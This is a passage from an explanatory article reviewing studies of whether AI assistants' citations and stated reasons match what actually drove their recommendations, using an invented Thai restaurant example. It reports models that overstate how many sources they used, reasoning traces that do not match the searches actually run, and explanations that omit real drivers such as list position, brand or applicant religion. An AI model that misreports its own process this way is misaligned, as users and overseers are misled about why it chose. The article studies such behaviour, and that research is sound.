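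The control also shows why some of the higher figures in this field are misleading. When Khan and Bhuyan altered passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence, the model cited them again somewhere in 79 to 90 per cent of its new answers. That rate is high partly because the researchers had selected passages that were already cited, and the model cited the unaltered ones every time. The 55 per cent that Wallat and colleagues found for similar passages is hard to interpret for the same reason. Their 57 per cent doesn't have this problem, since the first answer had not cited those passages. It is about three times Khan and Bhuyan's highest rate for such passages, which was 18.6 per cent for one of the search agents. Part of the gap may be due to the different models, and part to the counting, since Wallat and colleagues kept only the new answers that repeated the original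 phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan kept them all.

A citation that moved in these tests was a poor guide to where the answer came from. A citation that stayed in place does not prove that the answer came from the cited passage, because the model could have produced the answer without the passage and then matched the two. In a restaurant recommendation, the citation could move from a critic's long review of Lotus Table to a directory page that happens to contain the phrase "northern Thai food".

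### Which of two good sources gets the credit

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied a situation closer to ordinary use. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions by running its own web searches. It typically found 12 different pages per question and cited six, though the uncited pages may still have affected the answer.

The researchers picked 113 pairs of pages in which both pages supported the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, without changing the facts. The model then answered again from the same search results. On average, it cited the structured version 0.5 more times per answer than the prose version, which it cited about 2.7 times. It was also 4.5 percentage points more likely to cite the structured version at all, but that difference could be due to chance.

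Whether an answer cites a page depends partly on chance. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from identical material, whether they cited the page changed 15 per cent of the time. A food blog can therefore gain or lose its link without changing what it says about Lotus Table. Selvam and Ghosh note that they measured visible credit, not how much the model relied on a page.

The researchers also found that the first page in a set of search results was cited 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 42.8 per cent for the fifth. Most of this gap seems to come from differences between the pages, not their order. When the researchers moved the same page above or below its competitor, its citation rate differed by 7.9 percentage points in the main test and did not differ in a smaller follow-up.

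### When the model describes its own search

If someone asks a chatbot whether it read the reviews it names, a confident "yes" is predicted text, like the rest of its output, and may be wrong. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources or provides fresh information.

Tests have found mismatches of this type. According to Khan and Bhuyan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied two of the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan also tested, and found that the agents' reasoning traces did not always match the searches they issued, the information they retrieved or the answers they gave. Agent Ecosystem Testing asked an older OpenAI search model to report how many sources it had used, and the number was often higher than the number cited in its answer. In two of three runs, the model also skipped the search for a question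 about an unchanging fact. The test included only a handful of runs. An inflated count is also weaker evidence than an invented search would be, because a model may consult pages that it doesn't cite. Neither study shows how often a current assistant claims to have read restaurant reviews that it never fetched.

People who work with these systems can still rely on a model's own account of what it can see. A trade article in Search Engine Land lists the kinds of local business data that ChatGPT can and can't see, and says this was "confirmed" by asking ChatGPT a series of questions. Some or all of the list may be correct, but ChatGPT's answers are self-explanations, and a log of its searches would have been better evidence.

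### Does the name of the source affect the choice?

Even if the assistant fetched the city paper's article, the paper's name may have influenced it more than what the critic wrote. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a website's name affects models' choices when the content stays the same. The 12 models chose products, hotels and academic papers, but not restaurants.

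The researchers first had each model search the web and select results. They compared results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position in the list. Every model favoured some websites and avoided others. Ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com, for example, while half avoided Expedia.

These results still differed in their text, so Song and colleagues ran a second experiment on the names alone. They paired a result from a favoured website with one from an avoided website, again matching the requirements that each met. They removed the websites' names from the titles and descriptions, so only the web address identified the source. Each model then chose between the two results with the real addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders. If the address made no difference, the models would choose the result with the favoured address half the time.

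In the hotel test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna chose the result with the favoured address 60 per cent of the time and the one with the avoided address 40 per cent, a gap of 20 points. Luna is one of the models that ChatGPT uses to search for restaurant reservations. Across the 12 models, the gap for hotels ranged from 2.5 to 24.1 points, and for nine of them it was too large to be explained by chance. The gap for shopping ranged from 19.2 to 64.7 points.

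A preference for certain websites can also go along with worse choices. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results from the original searches in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model picked only one. The typical model picked the weaker result 68 per cent of the time when it came from a favoured website and the better one came from an avoided website, but only 2 per cent of the time when the websites were swapped. The website's name may not explain the whole difference, because the results also differed in other ways.

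Models seem to favour a particular website partly because information is missing. In one example, a shopper wanted Star Wars children's clothes for under $50, and neither result gave a price. The model chose the Walmart listing and explained in its reasoning trace that Walmart's prices are typically low. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, all five models they tested chose the favoured website less often, by 2.8 to 28.3 points.

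Instructions were less reliable. Telling the models that a website is unrelated to price made almost no difference. Telling them that the avoided retailer was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7.4 to 22.5 points, but only by replacing one assumption with another. Further training worked better on three small models that initially favoured Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. After training on examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, the models chose Amazon about half the time when the products were equally good.

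When an assistant credits "the press" for its choice of Lotus Table, a diner who opens the article and finds a glowing review still can't tell whether the review or the newspaper's name influenced the choice. A swap like this one could separate the two by showing the model the same review under the address of an unknown blog. Song and colleagues did not compare newspapers with blogs in this way, but they found no sign that models simply favour prestigious titles. Most models showed no clear preference for or against Condé Nast Traveler in hotel searches, or the New York Times in shopping searches. Restaurants may be different. The shopping example suggests that a name could matter most when the model has little other information, such as when a search result shows the newspaper's address and a headline about Lotus Table but none of the critic's opinions of the food.

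## Do the stated reasons match what moved the choice?

To find out whether a stated reason affected a choice, researchers need to control what the model reads about each option, vary the details independently, and collect the model's reasons. Unlike the restaurant studies, the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues did all three, so it is the closest known test of an explanation such as "I chose it for its reviews".

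The comparison comes from economics, which distinguishes stated preferences (what people say they want) from revealed preferences (what their choices show). As *Alignment Revisited* (2025) explains, the two often differ because people tend to state ideals or socially desirable answers, while real choices involve trade-offs. A diner may say in a survey that local ingredients matter most and then book the cheapest restaurant. The hotel experiment compares the reasons models gave with the revealed weights of the same features, measured from the models' choices.

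### Five hotels with random features

Each model received a traveller's request and five invented hotel cards, and had to name one hotel and give a reason in one or two sentences. The traveller was someone on a business trip, a family on a budget, or a couple who cared about sustainability. Software shuffled the cards and randomly set seven details on each: the guest rating, the number of reviews, the age of the latest review, the price, and whether the hotel belonged to a chain, had managers who answered reviews, and held a Green Key environmental certificate. The design called for 3,024 choices from each of the twelve models.

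Because the experiment assigned hotel features at random, it can show what caused a recommendation, which the Bali audit could not. On the invented cards, a hotel rated 4.7 was no more likely than one rated 3.9 to be cheap, independent or first in the list. So if the models recommended the 4.7 hotels more often, the rating caused the difference.

### How much each feature mattered

Baig and colleagues report each feature's influence as an average marginal component effect, the change in a hotel's chance of recommendation when that feature changes, averaged over all the combinations of other features and competitors in the experiment. For the guest rating, this amounts to the share of 4.7-rated hotels that the models recommended minus the share of 3.9-rated hotels they recommended.

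The models were 31.65 percentage points more likely to recommend a hotel rated 4.7 than one rated 3.9. A model picked one hotel out of five, so the average hotel had a 20 per cent chance. The three possible ratings appeared equally often, so the estimates imply that the models recommended about 6 per cent of the hotels rated 3.9, 16 per cent of those rated 4.3 and 38 per cent of those rated 4.7.

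| Feature | Change | Effect in percentage points | Importance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.65 | 35.7% |
| Price per night | $249 instead of $129 | −30.03 | 33.8% |
| Environmental certificate | Present instead of absent | +11.61 | 13.1% |
| Number of reviews | 2,100 instead of 45 | +8.31 | 9.4% |
| List position | Fifth instead of first | −3.68 | 4.1% |
| Ownership | Chain instead of independent | −1.79 | 2.0% |
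| Latest review | 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.55 | 1.7% |
| Management answers reviews | Yes instead of no mention | +0.11 (not significant) | 0.1% |

The importance share is the size of an effect, ignoring its plus or minus sign, as a percentage of the total. The sizes of the eight effects add up to 88.73 points. Rating accounts for 31.65 of these, so its share is 35.7 per cent.

These shares depend on the range of values the researchers chose. Raising the rating from 4.3 to 4.7 added 21.57 points. If the experiment had used only those two ratings and the other effects had stayed the same, rating's share would have been about 27 per cent and price's share would have been much larger. So rating may matter less on a shortlist of restaurants that all score between 4.5 and 4.7.

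The averages also hide differences among models and among travellers. The certificate's effect ranged from 0.2 points in one model to 29.9 in another. It was worth about $65 a night when the traveller was the sustainability-minded couple and $37 when it was the family. When a model cites sustainability, it could therefore be a major factor in the choice or one that hardly mattered, depending on the model and the traveller.

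### How often the models named each feature

In every model, the features with more influence on its choices tended to appear in more of its reasons. The researchers used keyword lists to count how many of 35,223 reasons mentioned each feature. They then ranked the features twice for each model, by how often it mentioned them and by how much they influenced its choices. The rank correlations between the two orders ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, with a median of about 0.69, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

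Large mismatches are possible even with a correlation of this size. If a model mentioned rating most often, followed by price, chain ownership, the certificate, the age of the latest review, the number of reviews, management's replies and list position, its correlation with the order in the table would be 0.67, even though chain ownership would have risen from sixth place to third and the number of reviews would have fallen from fourth to sixth. With only eight features to rank, 0.69 is also a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a single model. The fact that all twelve correlations were positive is stronger evidence that the match is not due to chance.

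Baig and colleagues point to three mismatches. The models almost never mentioned list position, which had an importance share of 4.1 per cent, and rarely mentioned the number of reviews, which had a share of 9.4 per cent. Chain or brand had a share of only 2.0 per cent, yet one model mentioned it in 55 per cent of its reasons.

The brand result may be less bad than it looks. Importance shares add up to 100 per cent, while one reason can mention several features, so the two kinds of percentage are not on the same scale. The 2.0 per cent is also an average over twelve models, and the model that kept mentioning brand may have given it more weight than the others did. Finally, a keyword count includes both "I chose it because it is independent" and "it is a chain, but the price is good", though only the first gives ownership as a reason for the choice.

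The effect of list position also varies by model. List order barely affected most models' choices, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. If all the models count equally, it accounts for more than half of the average effect, and the other eleven average only one or two points. A model that ignores list order can accurately leave it out of its reasons, but when Gemini 2.0 Flash did so, it omitted a factor that affected its choices almost as much as a top guest rating affected the average model's.

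### Why matching averages are not enough

Even a perfect correlation would not show that any particular explanation was faithful. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, 50 because of the rating and 50 because of the price, but always cites the other factor as its reason. Every explanation is false, yet the totals match the revealed weights exactly. A more likely case is a model that has learned how people usually justify a hotel booking. It will mention ratings and prices often, and will score well on this test even if its reasons have no connection to individual choices.

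To check a single explanation, researchers need an independent estimate of what drove that choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, made such estimates for choices between two medical drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four qualities, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. The model picked an option and named the quality that mattered most.

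The researchers used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each quality, then used the weights to predict its choices, and the reasons for them, in 100 new problems. For example, a model might give efficacy a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. If drug A is one level better on efficacy (1 × 2 = 2), drug B is two levels better on safety (2 × 1.5 = 3), and the drugs are otherwise equal, the prediction is that the model will choose B because of its safety.

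These predictions matched about 80 per cent of the models' choices, but the quality a model named matched the predicted one only 61 per cent of the time. The match rate for named qualities ranged from 37 to 85 per cent, depending on the model, its settings and the topic. A reasoning mode raised it for three of the four model families and lowered it for the fourth. Not every mismatch is a false explanation, because the predictions were themselves wrong about a fifth of the choices, and two qualities can matter almost equally. Still, a model's choices can evidently follow a regular pattern while its reasons for individual choices are much less reliable.

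### Why list position goes unmentioned

The models in the hotel experiment were asked only for a "reason", which could mean either a justification or a cause. List position doesn't justify booking a hotel, so the models were right to leave it out if they were being asked for a justification. But if they were being asked what caused the choice, any model that the order influenced gave an incomplete answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were unable to report the effect of position. A more direct test would be to ask them for everything that affected the choice, including the order of the cards.

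The limit of one or two sentences may also have led the models to omit small effects. But it doesn't explain why one model so often used that space to mention brand, or why the models didn't mention the number of reviews, which is a legitimate reason and had more than twice the influence of position. Part of the explanation may be that the cards printed the number of reviews next to the rating, and that a high rating influenced the models more when it was based on many reviews. A model that praised a hotel's "excellent rating" may have been responding to both numbers.

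Even when Baig and colleagues asked for the reason before the choice, the features' effects barely changed. This result is equally consistent with accurate reasons and with models that already leaned towards one hotel and wrote a reason to suit it.

### Weaknesses of the hotel experiment

The study is a preprint, and it contains some inconsistencies. Baig and colleagues count their prediction about hotel chains as confirmed, but they predicted that chain membership would help a hotel and found that it slightly hurt. Twelve models made 3,024 choices each, which should have produced 36,288 reasons. The analysis covers about a thousand fewer, yet Baig and colleagues report only 15 unreadable answers in the entire experiment. Neither problem overturns the main results, but both are worth clearing up. According to the introduction, the raw outputs are archived for inspection, but according to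 the data statement, they are available only on request.

One of the study's own checks also failed. The researchers took the hotels' names from a list of 40 that they considered neutral, such as Hotel Arden and Hotel Bellmore, and expected the names to have no effect. The names did have an effect, which the researchers describe as small. Because the software assigned the names at random, this doesn't undermine the estimates for rating or price, but the models' choices depended partly on a hotel's name, which is another poor reason for booking.

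The Claude and Gemini models never changed their choice when they saw the same cards again, which is also suspicious. The temperature was 0.7, which would normally produce some variation when two hotels are closely matched. The models may have had very firm preferences. The connection to them may also have ignored the temperature setting or returned stored answers, in which case the repeats don't measure how stable the choices were.

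The twelve models come from several generations, including Claude Fable 5 and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the largest position effect. Readers who rely on the results for the two older models should check whether Google still offered them in 2026.

Baig and Ali disclose that they work for Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company, and that it supplied the computing resources. Such a company could profit from knowing which features win recommendations, and the paper advises hotel managers on this. It is less obvious how the company would benefit from a finding that the models' explanations are incomplete.

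The experiment's most important limitation is the cards, which had no photographs or review text and listed every hotel's facts in the same few lines. The experiment also began after the search stage, with five candidates already chosen.

### Shopping agents that favour certain positions

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found larger position effects in shopping agents, which are programs that choose and buy products for a user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, they showed three models a mock shop page with eight products of one type, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each type of product, randomly varying the order, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

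All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. If position had no effect, each of eight identical products would be chosen 12.5 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the bottom-right one 4.5 per cent of the time, and either of the two in the middle of the top row about five times as often. The estimates for GPT-4.1 imply that it would choose the top-left one about 37 per cent of the time.

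Position affected the choice even without the page layout. When the agents received the products as a text list, which is closer to what a chatbot gets from a search tool, Claude chose the first of eight identical products about seven times as often as the last. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

The researchers then told the agents to ignore position and judge only the descriptions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels. The table shows the resulting odds ratios, where 1 means no preference.

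| Model | Top row against bottom row: usual request | Top row against bottom row: told to ignore position | First against last in text list: usual request | First against last in text list: told to ignore position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The instruction reduced most of these preferences but removed none of them. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change for Claude on the shop page, although the fall from 3.5 to 2.8 looks too large to be chance, given their margins of error. Information about the user made more difference. When the instruction also said the user was sensitive to price, Claude's ratio for the text list fell from 7.0 to 3.2, and GPT-4.1's preference for first place disappeared. The usual request said the user had no particular requirements,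 so position may matter most when the model has little other information.

On the shop page, the agents had to explain their reasoning before they chose, including the factors that influenced them, but position still affected their choices. The researchers did not systematically compare the explanations with these effects, but a simpler test shows how little an explanation can account for. Seven listings were identical and the eighth had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 still chose one of the seven 28.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 15.1 per cent. Anything good the agent could truthfully say about its pick was equally true of the other six, so only position or chance could explain why it chose that one.

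The researchers also read the explanations that agents gave when they did not choose the better option in this test and in similar ones about price. Some agents treated all the listings as identical. Others noticed the better listing but dismissed its advantage as insignificant or as a display error.

Position effects can also change when a developer updates a model. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and a slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row. All three models date from 2025. Two of the researchers, Allouah and Figueroa, work for the company MyCustomAI.

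### Newer models and longer descriptions

In a more recent experiment, position effects were weaker in larger models but had not disappeared. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms priced from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. Several small models favoured the first room so strongly that the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

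Among the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured the first room. The estimates for Gemini imply that first place was worth roughly HK$100 to HK$150 a night (US$13 to US$20 at the study's exchange rate), so it would change the choice only between closely matched rooms. This value is not far from the average of about $12 in the hotel-card experiment. For Llama, first place was worth about HK$660 to HK$960. GPT-4o showed no clear preference in one run and favoured the second room in the other.

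The length of a description also affected how much a feature counted. Some rooms included access to a hotel club, and the original text mentioned the club's breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues cut those details, the value the models placed on the club fell by about half. When they added boats and sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the value of the view almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models. Some of this is reasonable, since a club that offers breakfast is worth more to a guest. The models answered only "A" or "B", so they gave no reasons to compare with these results. But an explanation that cited the view could name a real factor and still leave out how much the description had contributed.

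### From hotels to restaurants

These experiments resemble the last step of a restaurant recommendation, when the assistant has several candidates and picks one. Search results are less uniform than hotel cards, but Baig and colleagues also presented the same facts as snippets from a review site, and no effect changed by more than 1.3 points. Ratings and list order can therefore probably both influence which retrieved restaurant a chatbot names, and its explanation will probably mention the rating far more often than the order. The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over, because a restaurant page may include a menu and long reviews, and a request for Thai food near the centre gives the model more criteria to use than a request for a good stapler.

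The hotel experiment covers only one of the three reasons given for Lotus Table, the good reviews, which it splits into a rating and a number of reviews. Both influenced the models, so an assistant that cites good reviews is probably naming something that matters on average. The cards included no newspaper articles or blog posts, and nothing comparable to a style of cooking. Press coverage might influence the models as much as a guest rating does, or it might be like hotel brand, which sounds relevant but had very little effect on the average model.

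The experiments also leave out much of an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. The hotel models did not search the web, and they gave their reason in the same short answer as their choice. Neither the hotel nor the shopping experiment tested the explanation a chatbot gives when a visitor asks "why Lotus Table?" afterwards. A closer test would use invented Thai restaurants, assign newspaper reviews and regional menus to them at random, and ask for the reasons both with the recommendation and in a later message. It could then check whether the assistant cites the newspaper more often when the review changed its choice than when the assistant would have picked the same restaurant anyway.

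## How can the faithfulness of an explanation be measured?

In the invented exchange, the assistant gave press coverage as one of its reasons for choosing Lotus Table. A researcher could check whether the coverage affected the choice with a counterfactual test. She would save the pages the assistant read, delete only the city paper's notice and run the request again. If the assistant now recommends Saffron Yard, the notice may have been decisive. If it still recommends Lotus Table, the notice may not have mattered.

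Most methods of measuring faithfulness build on this idea, but none of the studies in this section tested restaurant recommendations. Their models assessed loan applications, job applicants and medical records, answered common-sense questions, or explained computer code. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about restaurant recommendations.

### What one changed answer shows

A single switch to Saffron Yard proves little, because the assistant might have switched anyway. Suppose it recommends Lotus Table in 70 per cent of its answers and Saffron Yard in the rest, with or without the notice. A run with the notice and a run without it will then disagree 42 per cent of the time. In half of those cases, the run with the notice will pick Lotus Table and the other will pick Saffron Yard, so the notice will seem to have caused the recommendation even though it had no effect.

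Running each version of a prompt many times, and comparing how often a given answer appears, helps separate the effect of a change from chance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected 30 responses to each version. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so the names must have misled the model.

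The same case shows why it helps to change several things both separately and together. With only "max" renamed, Gemma gave the right range about 83 per cent of the time, so most of the error depended on having both names. By contrast, if the city paper and three blogs all praise Lotus Table, deleting either the paper's notice or all three blogs may change nothing, because the remaining coverage is enough. Either test alone would suggest that press coverage was irrelevant, and only deleting all of it would show that it mattered.

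Deleting text can also change more than the researcher intended. Without the notice, the name "Lotus Table" appears less often in the assistant's input, which might affect the recommendation regardless of what the critic wrote. A better test would replace the notice with a neutral item of the same length, such as an announcement of the restaurant's new opening hours.

Even a well-run test measures only an average effect. Suppose the assistant picks Lotus Table in 70 of 100 answers with the notice and in 40 of 100 without it. The assistant is then naming a real factor when it cites press coverage. But if the notice never counts against the restaurant, only about 30 of those 70 recommendations depended on it, and the test can't show whether a particular visitor's recommendation was one of them.

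### Checking what the explanation mentions

Once researchers know that a factor changed the answer, they can check whether the explanation mentions it. In an early version of this check, Madsen and colleagues (2024) asked models to identify or black out the words that mattered most, then tested whether the answer changed without them. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) argued that many such tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) points out that Madsen and colleagues did not limit how many words a model could pick, so it could do well by picking all of them.

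Another test, from 2023, inserts a word into a question. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the new word. Siegel and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2.5 72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and was asked whether the man was outdoors. The model was almost certain that the text didn't give enough information to tell. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave a 94 per cent probability that he was outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outside, and did not mention "greyish".

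This test has the same flaw, since an explanation that repeats the entire question will always include the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues therefore use a correlation, which compares how often explanations mention words that changed an answer with how often they mention words that made no difference. A model that repeats everything mentions both kinds equally often and scores zero.

They applied these tests to 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of three sets of questions. Short explanations scored higher on the correlation than long ones, but this is partly a side effect of the method. Most inserted words don't affect the answer. In one set of questions, only 1.4 per cent of them changed the answer of Qwen2.5 72B. A long explanation mentions many of these irrelevant words, which greatly lowers the correlation when relevant words are so rare.

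The following figures are invented, but the correlations come from the formula that Siegel and colleagues use:

| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a word that changed the answer | 30% of the time | 80% of the time |
| Mention a word that made no difference | 5% of the time | 40% of the time |
| Correlation if 1.4% of the words change the answer | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Correlation if half of the words change the answer | 0.33 | 0.41 |

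The short explanations look more faithful in one case and less faithful in the other, although they mention relevant and irrelevant words at the same rates in both. To avoid this problem, Siegel and colleagues asked models for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and combined the results into one score. The score ranges from 0.5, when what a model mentions is unrelated to what mattered, to 1, when the two match perfectly. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family.

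A longer explanation of why the chatbot recommended Lotus Table is not necessarily more or less faithful than a shorter one. A single sentence about reviews may leave out the factor that decided the recommendation, while a page comparing six restaurants on everything from parking to spice levels will probably include it, but the reader won't know which of the 20 details it was.

Siegel and colleagues also warn that their questions involve ordinary common sense, where a model that answers correctly has little reason to give an unfaithful explanation. A restaurant recommendation that depends partly on list order is a harder case, because the true explanation would sound like a poor reason.

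### Searching for factors that explanations leave out

A counterfactual test can only examine a factor that somebody has thought of. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors that a model acts on but doesn't mention. One language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests details that might affect a decision. For each suggestion, software writes two versions of many cases, one that emphasises the detail and one that removes or reverses it. The model being tested makes a decision on each version, and the researchers examine the pairs where its decisions differ.

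Each version was run only once, so some flips in the recommendation are bound to be random. Random flips should go in both directions about equally often, and McNemar's test checks whether the observed flips depart from that pattern. Suppose an assistant receives 200 different requests, each with and without a newspaper notice about Lotus Table. In 160 pairs the notice makes no difference. In 32 pairs the assistant picks Lotus Table only with the notice, and in eight it does so only without it. If the notice had no effect, the 40 flips should split roughly 20 to 20. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, so (32 − 8)² ÷ 40 = 14.4. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time, and one as high as 14.4 less than once in 1,000 tests.

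Arcuschin and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5 per cent because they were testing many details at once. They had another language model read the reasoning in the flipped pairs and judge whether it cited the detail as a reason. Repeating the detail did not count, so this is a better check than the keyword counts in the hotel experiment. If the reasoning cited the detail as a reason in more than 30 per cent of the flipped pairs, they no longer treated the detail as unverbalised.

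The main example uses 2,500 artificial loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than the same applicants without that affiliation, a difference of roughly 90 approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where its decision differed between the two versions. In one pair with identical finances, Claude rejected one application, saying the applicant's debt was too high for his income, and approved the other, saying his creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. The debt may have been a real consideration both times, but it can't explain why the decisions differed. An assistant could similarly describe the same 15-minute walk to a restaurant as a drawback in one answer and a pleasant stroll in another.

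Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on loans, job applications and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black. QwQ-32B also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish. The models' stated reasoning did not mention these preferences, and each effect was between 2.7 and 5.1 percentage points. Across the three tasks, the researchers also found unmentioned effects of the applicant's command of English and the formality of the writing. They use "bias" for any systematic effect of this kind, whether or not it is unfair.

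The evidence is weaker for a third of these effects, because their 95 per cent margins of error include zero. The 30 per cent threshold is also generous, since a factor can count as unverbalised even if the model cites it in more than a quarter of the flipped cases. The search can also miss factors that don't appear in the wording of a case. A model asked what might matter in a description of Lotus Table would probably suggest price and cuisine, but might not suggest the restaurant's place in the list.

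### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

A visitor could skip the experiment and ask the assistant, "What would have made you choose Saffron Yard instead?" The assistant might reply that it would have chosen Saffron Yard if Lotus Table had been rated 3.5 instead of 4.6. Unlike most explanations, this one makes a precise prediction, which a researcher can test by changing the rating to 3.5 and running the request again.

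*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested explanations of this kind, such as a claim that a patient with a blood pressure of 110 would have counted as low risk. The leading models nearly always proposed a change that did alter their answer, but it was usually much larger than necessary. Suppose the assistant would have switched to Saffron Yard if Lotus Table had been rated 4.4. If it tells the visitor that it would have switched at a rating of 3.5, the explanation is true but gives little idea of how much the rating mattered, and the visitor could wrongly conclude that Lotus Table won easily.

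The researchers also asked the models for the smallest change that would alter their answer. Changes closer to the minimum altered the answer less reliably. The models could identify which direction of change would alter their decision, but were poor at estimating how large the change had to be.

### Using the explanation to predict other choices

One way to measure an explanation's faithfulness is by how much it helps an observer predict the model's other choices. Researchers call this property simulatability. If the assistant chose Lotus Table for its northern Thai cooking, it should be less likely to choose the same restaurant with a southern Thai menu, and a visitor who knows the reason should be better able to predict that.

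*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the observer sees a question and the explanation, and predicts the answer. This can be too easy, because the explanation often reveals the answer. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original question, answer and explanation, and predicts the answer to an altered question.

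Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the second version into a score called normalised simulatability gain:

Gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

Observers see the original answer in both conditions, so only the explanation differs. Suppose they predict 70 per cent of the model's other choices correctly without the explanation and 79 per cent with it. They have improved by 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the gain is 9 ÷ 30, or 30 per cent. The gain would be 100 per cent if observers predicted every choice correctly with the explanation, and negative if they predicted less accurately with it than without it.

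The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about records from widely used datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a job. They also chose between two outcomes in moral dilemmas. The researchers paired each record with another from the same dataset that differed in no more than two details, and handled the dilemmas separately. This gave them 7,000 pairs. Five language models, four of them among the 18, acted as the observers.

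Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to about 37 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Explanations from GPT-5.2 raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5 to 82 per cent, a gain of 35 per cent. Beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a gain of 28 per cent, well below that of the much smaller Gemma model. The 75-model study, which Siegel also worked on, found steady improvement with size, so the effect of size seems to depend on the test.

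The gains also depended heavily on the topic, averaging 43 per cent for questions about diabetes and only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30 per cent on the dilemmas, so observers would have done better without its explanations. An average from medical and financial records is therefore a poor guide to restaurants. The gains shrank as the second record differed more from the first. An explanation of why Lotus Table beat Saffron Yard may help a visitor predict the chatbot's choice between two similar Thai restaurants, but not between a Thai restaurant and a steakhouse.

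For the Qwen models, explanations averaging 135 words helped observers more than reasoning traces averaging 722 words. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the useful information may be harder to find in a trace.

### How much of the gain comes from the model's own account

An explanation could improve an observer's predictions without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. For example, any sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease could help. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

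In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers then asked about an employee with more education and more years at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted a model's new answer correctly when given that model's explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

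Self-explanations also did slightly better on average in all five families. GPT-5 models gained 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models'. For Gemma, the figures were 35.0 and 33.2 per cent. Another model's explanation therefore provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit. If the same were true of restaurant recommendations, Gemini's explanation of why ChatGPT chose Lotus Table would be nearly as informative as ChatGPT's own.

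The small remaining advantage could be a sign of self-knowledge, but Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a different test, where they trained models to predict their own behaviour and each other's.

Some of the total gain may also come from correcting the observers' tendency to assume too often, without an explanation, that a changed record would mean a changed answer. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 39 per cent of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and in 20 per cent once it had the explanation. The two strongest observers made the mistake less often to begin with, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. A perceptive human reader might likewise gain less than the headline figures suggest. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included human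 participants in a similar test, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

### Explanations that mislead every observer

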